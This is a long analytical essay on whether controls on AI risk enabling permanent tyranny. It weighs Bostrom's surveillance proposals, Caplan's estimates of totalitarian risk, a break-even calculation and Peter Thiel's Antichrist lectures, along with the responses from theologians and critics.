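Surveillance in most countries would not be enough if one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom therefore wants a global institution able to make every state police its own population. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. This proposal should trouble libertarians more than any other part of the paper, because it would forbid the differences between countries that make it worthwhile to leave one for another.

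He also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. The United States and the Soviet Union both acknowledged the nuclear threat for decades, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. With a biological weapon, the warning might be a blog post that explains how to misuse a laboratory's latest result, and governments might have only hours or days to respond. One answer would be to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of its powers unused.

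### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He admits that he has written little about the difficulties of preventive policing and global governance, and almost nothing about their possible harms, because both are already well known. He asks readers not to infer that the objections are weak.

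Bostrom names some of the harms. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Bostrom calls an unused surveillance system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He chose the name of the freedom tag to sound Orwellian, as a reminder of how a government could use it.

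The paper concludes that the hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen both surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. It "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against them. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and closer tracking of key materials and equipment.

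Critics who treat the paper as a blueprint omit these warnings, as Thiel does when he cites it as evidence of a drive towards world government. The paper is still not neutral, though. Bostrom writes that the protection offered by surveillance and global governance is a considerable reason to bring them about, and that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might reduce that risk by forestalling a worse one built in a crisis. A libertarian could draw a similar case for modest early regulation from Higgs, but the argument is much less persuasive when the early measure is a camera around everyone's neck, because a government that already had such a system when a crisis came would need to build little more to become totalitarian.

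### Why tyrannies ended, and why a world state might not

Caplan, of George Mason University, published his essay "The totalitarian threat" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He defines totalitarian regimes as those that try to remake human behaviour through terror and an all-embracing ideology, with one party controlling the media, the army and the economy. Totalitarian regimes have mostly been short-lived, although ordinary dictatorships have often lasted a long time, and Caplan asks whether that was inherent or a lucky accident. He thinks the evidence favours an accident, though he concedes that there are few cases and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one.

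Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Caplan argues that their regimes softened because the next leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands. Caplan rejects the common view that the systems collapsed because they did not work, since Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He argues that the Soviet Union might have survived if the Politburo had considered only hardliners in 1985 instead of appointing Gorbachev.

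Succession is therefore the weak point, and Caplan thinks successors probably lose faith mainly because they compare their country with others. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as Albania did under communism and North Korea still does, but then it stops learning from abroad and eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

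A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better-run country to visit, and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. This adds to the exit argument, because the example of other countries exposes bad laws and also undermines bad rulers' confidence. It also gives a reason, which Kant did not consider, why a world despotism might not collapse as he expected. But it is far from proving that such a despotism would be permanent, since heirs can quarrel over power, provinces can secede, and rulers can lose faith in an ideology without seeing how other countries live.

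Caplan relies on future technology to close some of these gaps, and he fears other technologies more than surveillance. He argues that totalitarian governments were already stable without telescreens, and that after Stalin the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to such a regime comes from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify them, and drugs might make people docile. If medicine could keep a ruler alive indefinitely, succession would rarely be a problem. Writing in 2008, Caplan did not discuss AI officials that always follow their instructions, which might serve a ruler better than any of these technologies.

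He expects world government, if it comes, to come gradually and by consent, much as the European Economic Community grew into the European Union. In one of his examples, countries that despair of solving environmental problems treaty by treaty create a global agency and press the holdouts to join. Because environmental rules affect so much of the economy, an agency strong enough to do its job would end up running a large part of its members' domestic policy. An agency that controlled the world's computing power could grow in the same way.

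Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger would come later, when no free country remained outside it. Bostrom also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly on the technology for long enough. If he was wrong, an international agreement to slow the AI race could help prevent a world state from forming this way, although enforcing the agreement might itself lead to one.

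Caplan's advice is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's. He warns that people who want countries to unite against global threats should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". But he accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. He doubts warnings of doom because few past problems proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and countries that waged total war on poverty often starved. That record is good evidence about poverty but much weaker evidence about extinction, since nobody could have survived to record a correct prediction of it.

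### The 5% estimate

Caplan is unusual in giving numbers. He estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3% when parents remain free to decide how to use it and 10% when governments extensively regulate it. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he repeated the 5% estimate and said a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people think.

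These are one economist's guesses, as he readily admits, and he derives them from no model or data set. Their structure is more informative than their size. The probability is 250 times higher with one country than with at least as many as today, so nearly all of Caplan's concern is about political unification. If those were the only two possibilities, and q were the chance of a single world state, his figures would imply

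25q + 0.1(1 − q) = 5,

which makes q about 20%. Since the number of countries could also fall without reaching one, and such worlds would presumably carry some risk of their own, his figures imply a chance of no more than about 20%.

A treaty that paused AI would not by itself reduce the number of countries, so Caplan's estimates, taken literally, give little reason to fear it unless it makes political unification more likely. His essay remains a standard reference. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on socially useful careers, cites it.

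### Controls that add to the danger

Caplan was writing about world government in general, but in 2023, as proposals to halt frontier training spread, some critics applied his reasoning to control of AI hardware. They argued that draconian measures can themselves raise the risk of an irrevocable catastrophe. Whoever ran a worldwide system of compute control would hold great power, partly because enforcement would have to be severe and so much depends on computing. A political leader might use that power to become impossible to remove. The critics thought this danger especially serious because democracy was already weakening in many countries, and they pointed out that a future of vast suffering without liberty could be worse than no future at all.

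They also rejected the comparison with nuclear material. An inspector can track uranium without knowing how people use the electricity it generates, whereas AI chips are general-purpose tools. The argument is compatible with some controls, including export limits and identity checks on large customers. They mainly asked that advocates of stricter controls count the risk on both sides.

Katja Grace, who considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule, argued in November 2026 that a badly designed rule will very often just slow AI down by accident, so its harms should be counted among those of regulating too much. She compares people who fear that a pause would never end to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again. She argues that later generations are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe, and she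 sees no reason to think that people today would decide so much better than those generations would. A reader commenting on *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a discussion of Bostrom's later views on AI, argued similarly that humanity would have a thousand years to correct the mistake of too much caution, but that everyone would be dead after too little.

Both replies concern delay, and neither removes the worry that the enforcer of a pause might outlast it. The commenter expects people to correct their mistake within a thousand years, but the tyranny Caplan describes lasts at least that long. How much that matters depends on how likely the enforcer is to become a tyrant.

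### A break-even calculation

Let *a* be the number of percentage points by which a control reduces the risk of extinction from AI, and *t* the number of points it adds to the risk of permanent tyranny. Let *L* be the badness of permanent tyranny relative to extinction, so that *L* = 1 means they are equally bad. Leaving aside all other costs and benefits, the control is worth having when

*a* > *t* × *L*, or equivalently *t* < *a* / *L*.

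Suppose, for illustration, that a control cuts AI risk by 4 points and that *L* is 0.8. The break-even point is 4 / 0.8 = 5, so the control is worthwhile if it adds less than 5 points of tyranny risk. If it cuts AI risk by only 2 points, the break-even point falls to 2.5.

The control might also prevent some tyranny. Without it, a ruler with a centralised AI police force might suppress any revolt. Bostrom raises this possibility in a note, and some of the evidence about AI supports it. If the control removes *r* points of this tyranny, the limit becomes *a* / *L* + *r*. With a cut of 4 points and *r* = 3, the enforcer could add up to 8 points before the control did more harm than good.

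The results change a great deal with *L*:

| What the control does | Limit if *L* = 0.2 | Limit if *L* = 0.8 | Limit if *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts AI risk by 4 points | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Works half as well (2 points) | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cuts AI risk by 4 points and removes 3 points of AI-made tyranny | 23 | 8 | 5 |

Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is twice as bad as extinction should reject a control that adds 3 points of tyranny risk to remove 4 points of AI risk, even though it makes a catastrophe less likely overall. Someone who thinks tyranny is much less bad, perhaps because its subjects would still have lives worth living, could readily accept the same control. The 3 points of AI-made tyranny are easy to overstate, because if the enforcer keeps advanced AI for its own use, the control may just transfer that danger from other rulers to the enforcer.

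Published estimates help very little with these inputs. Many people have published guesses at the chance that AI will cause extinction, but *a* is the amount by which one particular control would reduce that chance. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a pause to remove two-fifths of it would set *a* at 4 percentage points, and the two-fifths would be at least as speculative as the 10%.

Caplan suggests only that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put *L* above 1. He also thinks that drugs or genetic engineering could produce a docile population whose rulers needed little violence, and some people would assign that outcome a much lower *L*. The value also depends on how long the tyranny lasts. One that ended after a thousand years would meet Caplan's definition, but if a million good years followed, the loss would be tiny compared with extinction.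 His 5% therefore includes some regimes that would not be permanent, and it covers a period far longer than people expect to have for deciding what to do about AI.

Caplan's figures can give a rough value for *t* if his two conditional probabilities measure the effect of political unification, which he did not claim. Moving from a world with at least as many countries as now to a single state would then add 24.9 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. A pause treaty that raised the chance of a single state by 10 points would add about 2.5 points. To reach the 5-point limit in the first example, the treaty would have to raise that chance by about 20 points, which is roughly the highest total chance his figures allow. Such an increase seems far-fetched for a treaty confined to large data centres, but less so for an authority that could inspect every computer.

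## Peter Thiel's argument about the Antichrist

Peter Thiel thinks people who are frightened enough of extinction will give a tyrant the power to rule the world. He tells this as a story about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition takes Christ's place and rules the earth shortly before the end of the world. If Thiel is right, warnings about AI add to the risk of tyranny even when they are true. The break-even calculation would then be wrong to treat extinction and tyranny as separate risks, and anyone who puts a high value on *a* should expect a higher *t* as well.

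Thiel leaves open how literally he means "Antichrist". In an interview recorded in October 2024 by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, he said that the Antichrist could be a person, a type of person such as Nero or Napoleon, or a system such as communism. In each form it aims at a single world state. Readers can assess that political claim without taking a view on prophecy.

### From private islands to private lectures

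Thiel was looking for an escape from government long before he lectured on the Antichrist. In "The Education of a Libertarian", a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute's online journal, he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He despaired because, as he argued in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2009), too much debt, encouraged by government guarantees, had caused a financial crisis, and the response was more debt and more government. *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* (Chait, 2016) recounts that Thiel went on to discuss space colonies and private islands where a small government might survive. By 2016 he had returned to ordinary politics and given more than a million dollars to help elect Donald Trump.

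His other long-standing theme is technological stagnation. *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (New Savanna, 2025) reproduces the start of a June 2025 New York Times interview in which Douthat reminds Thiel of his old essay "The End of the Future". Thiel argued there that technological progress had mostly stalled and that computers were a smaller breakthrough than people had hoped.

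He brought these themes together in four private lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in September and October 2025. Recordings and transcripts soon leaked. Reuters, the Guardian and the Washington Post obtained material and confirmed that it was genuine, according to *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, an article in the newsletter The Nerd Reich, whose author also had the transcripts. Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026, to Rome in March and to Nashville in the autumn. Politico obtained recordings of the first two Nashville lectures. Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, reports that the Nashville series lasted about six hours over four Mondays and that Thiel never said who the Antichrist was. Thiel also wrote two essays with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious journal.

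### How fear could bring a tyrant to power

Thiel starts from two works of fiction, a 1900 short story about the Antichrist by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the novel *Lord of the World*, written a few years later by the English Catholic priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man becomes ruler of the world, but neither author gives a believable account of how, which Thiel calls a plot hole. The Antichrist makes hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember afterwards, and people submit.

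Thiel thinks the atomic bomb gave people a strong reason to want a world government. Readers in 1900 had little reason to want one for protection, because they could not imagine a weapon that might end the world. The 1946 film *One World or None* presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life and death. The essay *Voyages to the End of the World*, in First Things, adds that Robert Oppenheimer agreed there could be no permanent peace without world government. The essay's clearest illustration is Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of New Yorkers and frightens the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government.

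In Thiel's account, the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it. His slogan would be "peace and safety", a phrase from the First Letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel has nothing against peace or safety, but he thinks promising safety gets a politician much more power now, when the alternative is the destruction of everything, than it would have in 1750. He expects the Antichrist to look like a great humanitarian, a philanthropist, even an effective altruist.

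History supports this theory less well than fiction does. People feared nuclear war intensely for more than forty years, and no world government resulted. Thiel and Wolfe say that the Cold War interrupted the effort to create one, which is plausible, but it means that fear of a weapon is not enough unless governments fear it more than they fear one another. It is far from clear that the United States and China fear AI more than they fear each other.

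Thiel's reasons for dreading a world state come partly from René Girard, his mentor at Stanford. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying each other, which makes them rivals for the same things. He thought a community divided by this rivalry restores peace by turning on a single victim, whom it sincerely believes to be guilty. Thiel told Peter Robinson in a Hoover Institution interview that a world state would be the biggest possible crowd, with nobody left outside it. This adds to the exit argument, since foreign countries offer both somewhere to flee and people outside the crowd who can see that it is wrong. Bryan Caplan's point about communist officials who lost faith after travelling abroad is similar and better supported by evidence.

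Thiel also argues that a government able to prevent Armageddon would have to watch everyone. Robinson quoted Nick Bostrom's paper on vulnerable worlds, and Thiel replied that stopping people from programming dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". Thiel offered no argument for this, and it does not follow from Bostrom's paper, whose case for watching everyone depends on individuals or small groups being able to cause mass destruction.

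### Taxes without exit, and a world without growth

Thiel also has what he calls more prosaic worries, such as how high taxes would be in a world state that nobody could leave. He compares such a state to East Germany with no escape. An American who dislikes California's taxes can at least move to Texas or Florida.

He argued in San Francisco that governments had already built some of this system. *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that he named tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system". His examples included the Patriot Act, the US Treasury and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. He connected them to a passage in the Book of Revelation where nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. According to AFP's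 *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), he complained that hiding one's money had become difficult and that the rich had only an "illusion of power and autonomy".

This is the best-supported part of the argument, because the system exists and governments do use it to reach people abroad. It is also evidence that countries can restrict exit without forming a world government, if they share information and one of them dominates the payments network. An international registry of chips might work similarly. But the example gives little support to Thiel's theory about fear. Terrorism helps to explain the Patriot Act, but governments signed tax treaties to raise revenue, not because they feared an apocalypse.

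Thiel also argues that stagnation can lead to tyranny without a world state. He told Robinson that dangerous technologies were less dangerous than a society with no growth. If the economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, so he expects people to become nastier and politics to become more autocratic. Girard's theory of rivalry would predict the same. Fortune (2026) reports that Thiel treats stagnation, growing bureaucracy and reliance on supranational bodies as signs that the modern era is ending.

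AI matters so much to Thiel because he sees little progress anywhere else. He told Douthat that without AI there was "just nothing going on". On this view, a successful pause on AI would make tyranny more likely by removing the main hope of growth, even if the pause's inspectors behaved perfectly.

### Legionnaires and restrainers

In his first San Francisco lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist like Dr Strangelove. In the twenty-first century, he said, the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In the next lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that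 Thiel sees legionnaires as naive people, not necessarily wicked ones, who help to build institutions that a future tyrant could take over.

This badly misdescribes the views of Bostrom, who thinks that ending technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe. It also misdescribes the views of Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty against superintelligence but does not oppose science in general.

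Thiel's history of the Antichrist creates a further difficulty for his argument, because it may implicate AI companies as well as regulators. He and Wolfe read Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) as a coded story about an Antichrist who intends to conquer the world with technology. Bacon's fictional island depends on a secretive research college that has near-total power over nature and decides which of its inventions to publish. Thiel and Wolfe argue that nuclear weapons later destroyed public faith in science, so a modern Antichrist would do better to exploit fear of it. That may be right, but conquest through technology is still possible, and Bacon's college resembles a secretive AI company at least as closely as a regulator.

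Thiel sets the *katechon*, Greek for something that restrains, against the Antichrist. In the Second Letter to the Thessalonians, Paul mentions a restrainer who holds back the "man of sin" until the appointed time. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, applied the idea to politics. According to the Association of Catholics in Ireland, he identified a universal world order with the Antichrist and thought that several great powers, each dominating its own region, could prevent such an order. Farrow (2026) writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. Palaver is very unlikely to have meant to win Thiel over to them, since Bullard, in *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, describes the theologian who introduced them to Thiel as peace-loving.

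Thiel's main candidate for the restrainer is the United States, especially during the Cold War, when anti-communism opposed a rival plan to unite the world. But he also thinks America is the most likely Antichrist, because no other country has the military, financial and ideological power to create a world state. Large private fortunes are another possible restraint. Dastin (2025), in *Peter Thiel in talk on ‘Antichrist’ says he told Elon Musk*, reports for Reuters that Thiel urged Musk to abandon a pledge to give most of his wealth to charity. Thiel consulted actuarial tables and told him that Musk's chance of dying within a year was equivalent to giving $1.4 billion to Bill Gates, or about 0.3% of the $486 billion Musk was then worth. Safety advocates reason similarly about extinction when they multiply a small probability by an enormous loss, but Thiel has not publicly made this calculation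 for AI and tyranny.

Thiel proposes no programme for avoiding both the Antichrist and Armageddon. He prefers the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" to "One world or none?" because two bad options make people look for a third, while the older slogan makes world government sound like the only way to survive. His most practical suggestion to Robinson was that people who do not believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, since believers neglect the details. The same advice would suit a treaty on AI, because a negotiator who feared world government would probably insist on narrow powers, an expiry date and a right to withdraw.

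### The argument without the theology

The political argument survives without the Bible. In secular terms it runs like this:

1. Totalitarian governments often gain power by claiming that they need it to protect society from a greater threat.
2. People should therefore be suspicious of demands for costly action against a threat that is not really so large.
3. The movement for AI safety makes such demands. AI will not be transformative enough to be very dangerous, and restricting it would be costly because it is the only likely source of growth, without which people fight over what there is.
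4. Society should therefore accept more risk from new technology in return for growth.

The opening premise is true, and Robert Higgs's work on crises supports a milder form of it. But it does not show that most people who warn of a threat are would-be tyrants. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of governments turn tyrannical, that 90% of these first proclaim an emergency, and that 30% of the rest do so too. The chance that a government proclaiming an emergency will turn tyrannical is then

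0.018 / (0.018 + 0.294) ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. That is nearly three times the original figure, and a good reason for limits and oversight, but in this example about 94% of the governments that proclaimed an emergency would not become tyrannies.

The next premise depends entirely on the threat being "not really so large". People's alarm can't settle how large it is, so someone has to find out. Thiel gives no test for telling a true warning from the Antichrist's, and both would mention Armageddon and recommend caution. He doesn't deny that true warnings exist. In the first half of the Hoover Institution interview, he said that the apocalyptic potential of nuclear weapons and AI deserved to be taken seriously.

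Lichtenberg objects that this closes the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with someone who thinks its supporters are the Antichrist's legionnaires. Thiel could reply that a warning should be judged by its proposed remedy, and is suspicious when it comes with a demand for power that nobody could check or escape. That would be a sensible rule. It would exclude a world police force but allow a law that makes companies publish their safety tests, along with much else that the supposed legionnaires ask for.

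Thiel ranks tyranny above extinction for a different reason, which is that everybody talks about Armageddon and nobody worries about the Antichrist. Neglect can justify spending extra time on a problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is, and some dangers are neglected because they are remote. The claim of neglect is also doubtful. Farrow calls it "odd (and untrue)", and Caplan and Bostrom had both written about permanent tyranny years before the lectures.

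Thiel's premise about AI is in tension with his modest expectations for it. He told Douthat that AI was more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and roughly comparable to the internet in the late 1990s. He doubted that it would be enough to end stagnation. He also doubts that a lack of intelligence is holding progress back, since society already has many clever people and does not know what to do with them. If he is right, a pause would do relatively little harm, because AI would not have ended stagnation anyway.

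Thiel's position is not strictly contradictory, since a technology could be too weak to kill everyone and still be the best available source of growth. But it requires AI to fall within a narrow range, important enough that slowing it leads to tyranny and limited enough that rushing it is safe. His June 2025 estimate already looks low. Dario Amodei argues for a slowdown because AI now helps to build its successors, which the internet of the 1990s never did.

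It also isn't obvious that slow growth produces tyranny. Thiel himself says that technology has fallen short of the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s, yet the communist governments of eastern Europe fell during the decades he finds disappointing. Strictly, his claim is about zero growth, which most rich countries have had little experience of. A pause on the largest training runs wouldn't cause zero growth if companies kept selling their existing models.

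Finally, Thiel suggests that a world state would not even prevent Armageddon, because the Antichrist comes before the catastrophe in the biblical accounts. He told Robinson that AI might "still go mad" under the best of communist governments. If controls never reduced the risk from AI, *a* would be zero, no sacrifice of liberty could be worthwhile, and the dispute would be settled in his favour. But he bases his claim that a world state would fail on the order of events in prophecy, and gives no reason to think that inspectors or export controls would not work.

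### Theologians and the pope

Thiel's biblical evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. The verse in First Thessalonians warns that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying "peace and safety", but it does not name the Antichrist or attribute the words to him. Interpreters usually take it to mean that people will feel secure and be caught by surprise. Some link it to a passage in Jeremiah, where false prophets answer warnings of invasion by saying that all is well. On that reading, the verse fits people who dismiss warnings about AI better than people who make them.

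Paul's restrainer, the katechon, is even harder to use. In an interview with Le Grand Continent, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro notes that the word occurs only twice in the Bible, both times in the same passage, and that theologians handle it with caution. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife adds that Paul never explains what the restrainer is, so Thiel's choice of candidates for the role reveals more about Silicon Valley than about Paul. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* argues that Thiel uses Girard's ideas to bless a power that keeps order by force, although Girard wanted to expose the violence by which communities keep order.

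The Irish Catholic association's essay also describes a middle course that Thiel leaves out, in which nations accept limits on their sovereignty without merging into a centralised world state. Kant's league and Hayek's federation were such plans. Thiel's dilemma is much weaker if such a union can last, though anyone who fears the ratchet will ask how its members could keep its powers from growing.

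The strongest Catholic reaction came when Thiel lectured in Rome in March 2026. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who has advised two popes on technology, wrote an essay calling Thiel's view an "American heresy", with a subtitle about whether he should be burned at the stake. According to Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026), it is unclear whether the subtitle was a joke. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, quotes a complaint in Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, that Thiel's description of the Antichrist covered "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". The Catholic universities first associated with the event denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. None of these responses was a formal Church ruling.

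Thiel answered in July with *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in First Things. He dismissed the charge of heresy as political, a matter of "heresy against the liberal consensus", and claimed the late Pope Benedict XVI as an ally. He and Wolfe collected passages in which Benedict spoke of the Antichrist's growing power, some from letters and interviews after his resignation in 2013. They suggest that Benedict's suspect was the liberal theologian Hans Küng, who hoped that a "World Ethos" shared by all religions would bring peace among nations.

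Scholars disagree about this portrait. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* finds that Thiel and Wolfe have proved their main thesis, that Benedict believed he was living in the end times. The Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. The dispute hardly affects the case against AI governance. In the passages that Thiel and Wolfe quote, Benedict was worried about an anti-Christian creed and the social punishment of people who oppose it, not about regulating technology. A shared ethical code for religions is also very different from an inspectorate for data centres.

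Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared in May 2026 and deals with protecting the human person in the age of AI. He has also urged companies to build ethical guardrails into their models. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival in July that Leo was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because regulation would slow American companies and help China win the AI race. In Nashville, according to Tuddenham, Thiel said that Leo had taken up the subject of AI to distract people from the Church's sexual abuse scandals, and that Barack Obama had done so because the Democrats had no other ideas.

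The remarks about motives would not show that the pope was wrong even if they were true. The remark about China is a substantive argument, but it conflicts with Thiel's main one. A slowdown that binds only American companies could strengthen a rival, and a world with strong rivals is the opposite of a world state. An agreement that also bound China would answer this objection but revive the fear of global enforcement. Thiel can consistently oppose both kinds of slowdown, but he cannot consistently claim that the same proposal would help China win and leave no country outside the system.

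### Palantir, Yudkowsky and the charge of self-interest

Many critics think the argument is too convenient. Arc summarises the San Francisco lectures as the claim that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel. Lichtenberg argues in more detail that Thiel has opposed regulators on economic grounds for thirty years, and that the bodies he now finds spiritually dangerous are largely the ones that could restrict his investments. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere.

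Self-interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument false. Thiel also once funded the research he now attacks, which complicates the charge of self-interest. According to a book about OpenAI quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, he began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2005. The following year, he helped create an annual summit for AI researchers and futurists. He is therefore unlikely to have dismissed the case for AI risk out of ignorance.

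A more serious problem for the argument is Thiel's role at Palantir, which he co-founded and chairs, and which sells governments software to combine and search large collections of data. If the danger is a state that can watch everyone, a company that improves surveillance tools may add more to it than an activist who asks for a treaty. Douthat put this to Thiel in 2025. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a commentary on the Nashville lectures, Smiley (2026) argues that Thiel's wealth, influence and technology make him fit his own description of the Antichrist rather well. In March 2026, Italian members of parliament demanded more openness about their government's dealings with Palantir.

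Thiel's theory of the restrainer suggests that a free country needs strong intelligence tools to resist worse powers. But he also says the United States could become the Antichrist, in which case it would already have those tools.

Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief. The reaction in Rome later gave this some support. But the reply does not address the political argument, because an enforcer could become a tyrant whether or not Paul predicted it.

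Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost twenty-five years, offers the fullest defence. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale argues that people need a model to think about an unfamiliar danger, and that even a poor one is useful if they improve it. He sees the Antichrist as a model of how a state devoted to total safety might arise, and says that Thiel leaves open what he literally believes. He stresses that a restrainer can turn into what it restrains, and applies this to the United States and to efforts to save people from AI.

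This is a reasonable defence of the lectures as an exercise, but a model improves only if its users say what would count against it, and Thiel has named no observation that would lead him to accept a global limit on AI. Lonsdale's appeal to his friend's record as an investor in Facebook and SpaceX is an even weaker defence, as one of his readers pointed out. Another reader, the former Navy SEAL Sam Havelock, thought superhuman AI itself was a good match for the false god in Revelation, so the imagery can be used to support either side.

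### Where Thiel is a libertarian

An article in Reason found the lectures surprisingly libertarian. Thiel calls himself a "humble classical liberal" who departs from that position only in his fear of the Antichrist. He warns that talk of catastrophe leads to a larger state, much as Higgs did, although he does not mention Higgs's book. He also makes familiar libertarian complaints about financial surveillance. He distrusts any union of religious and state authority, and worries that Vice President JD Vance, his former associate and a Catholic convert, is too close to the pope. The article suggests that Thiel's refusal to prescribe a solution may be the most libertarian thing about the lectures.

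Other remarks fit less well. Thiel speaks of "lame libertarian abstractions" and prefers the anti-communism of the Cold War, when he says one could do some pretty bad things because the communists were so much worse. He praises the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s as a rogue body outside the State Department. Here he uses an emergency to justify state power, which he warns against when the emergency is AI. He could answer that the CIA served one country among many and was limited by foreign rivals, which a world state would not have. But the ratchet argument applies to national agencies too, and a libertarian who accepts it has as much reason to distrust a rogue intelligence service as an AI regulator.

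## The case made by other investors and technologists

Most investors and engineers who oppose AI safety rules do not rely on Thiel's theology. Many object that a rule would cost too much or favour large companies, which can be true of a rule that is still worth having. Some also make the larger claim that safety rules would give someone total control over what people can say or compute. Both kinds of claim often appear in the same essay, but evidence that a rule is expensive does little to show that it leads to tyranny.

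### Cartels and the cost of delay

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known statement of the capture argument. Andreessen uses Yandle's terms to divide supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who are sincere believers, and "bootleggers", chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He thinks the bootleggers win, and cites banking as proof. After the 2008 crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the same banks are now much larger.

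This example is weaker than it looks, because a bank's size is a poor measure of its safety, and the banks' size should be compared with what it would have been without the law. Lobbying for weaker rules can also end badly. In 2018 Congress freed many mid-sized banks from the strictest supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for such a change, collapsed three months before Andreessen's essay appeared.

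Andreessen also says that people who are paid to warn about AI are probably bootleggers. By that standard he is one too, since his firm invests in AI startups and he has long sat on the board of Meta. The essayist Alan Jacobs, who published a hostile annotated copy of Andreessen's text, followed one of the links meant to show that universities pay people to attack AI. The link led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

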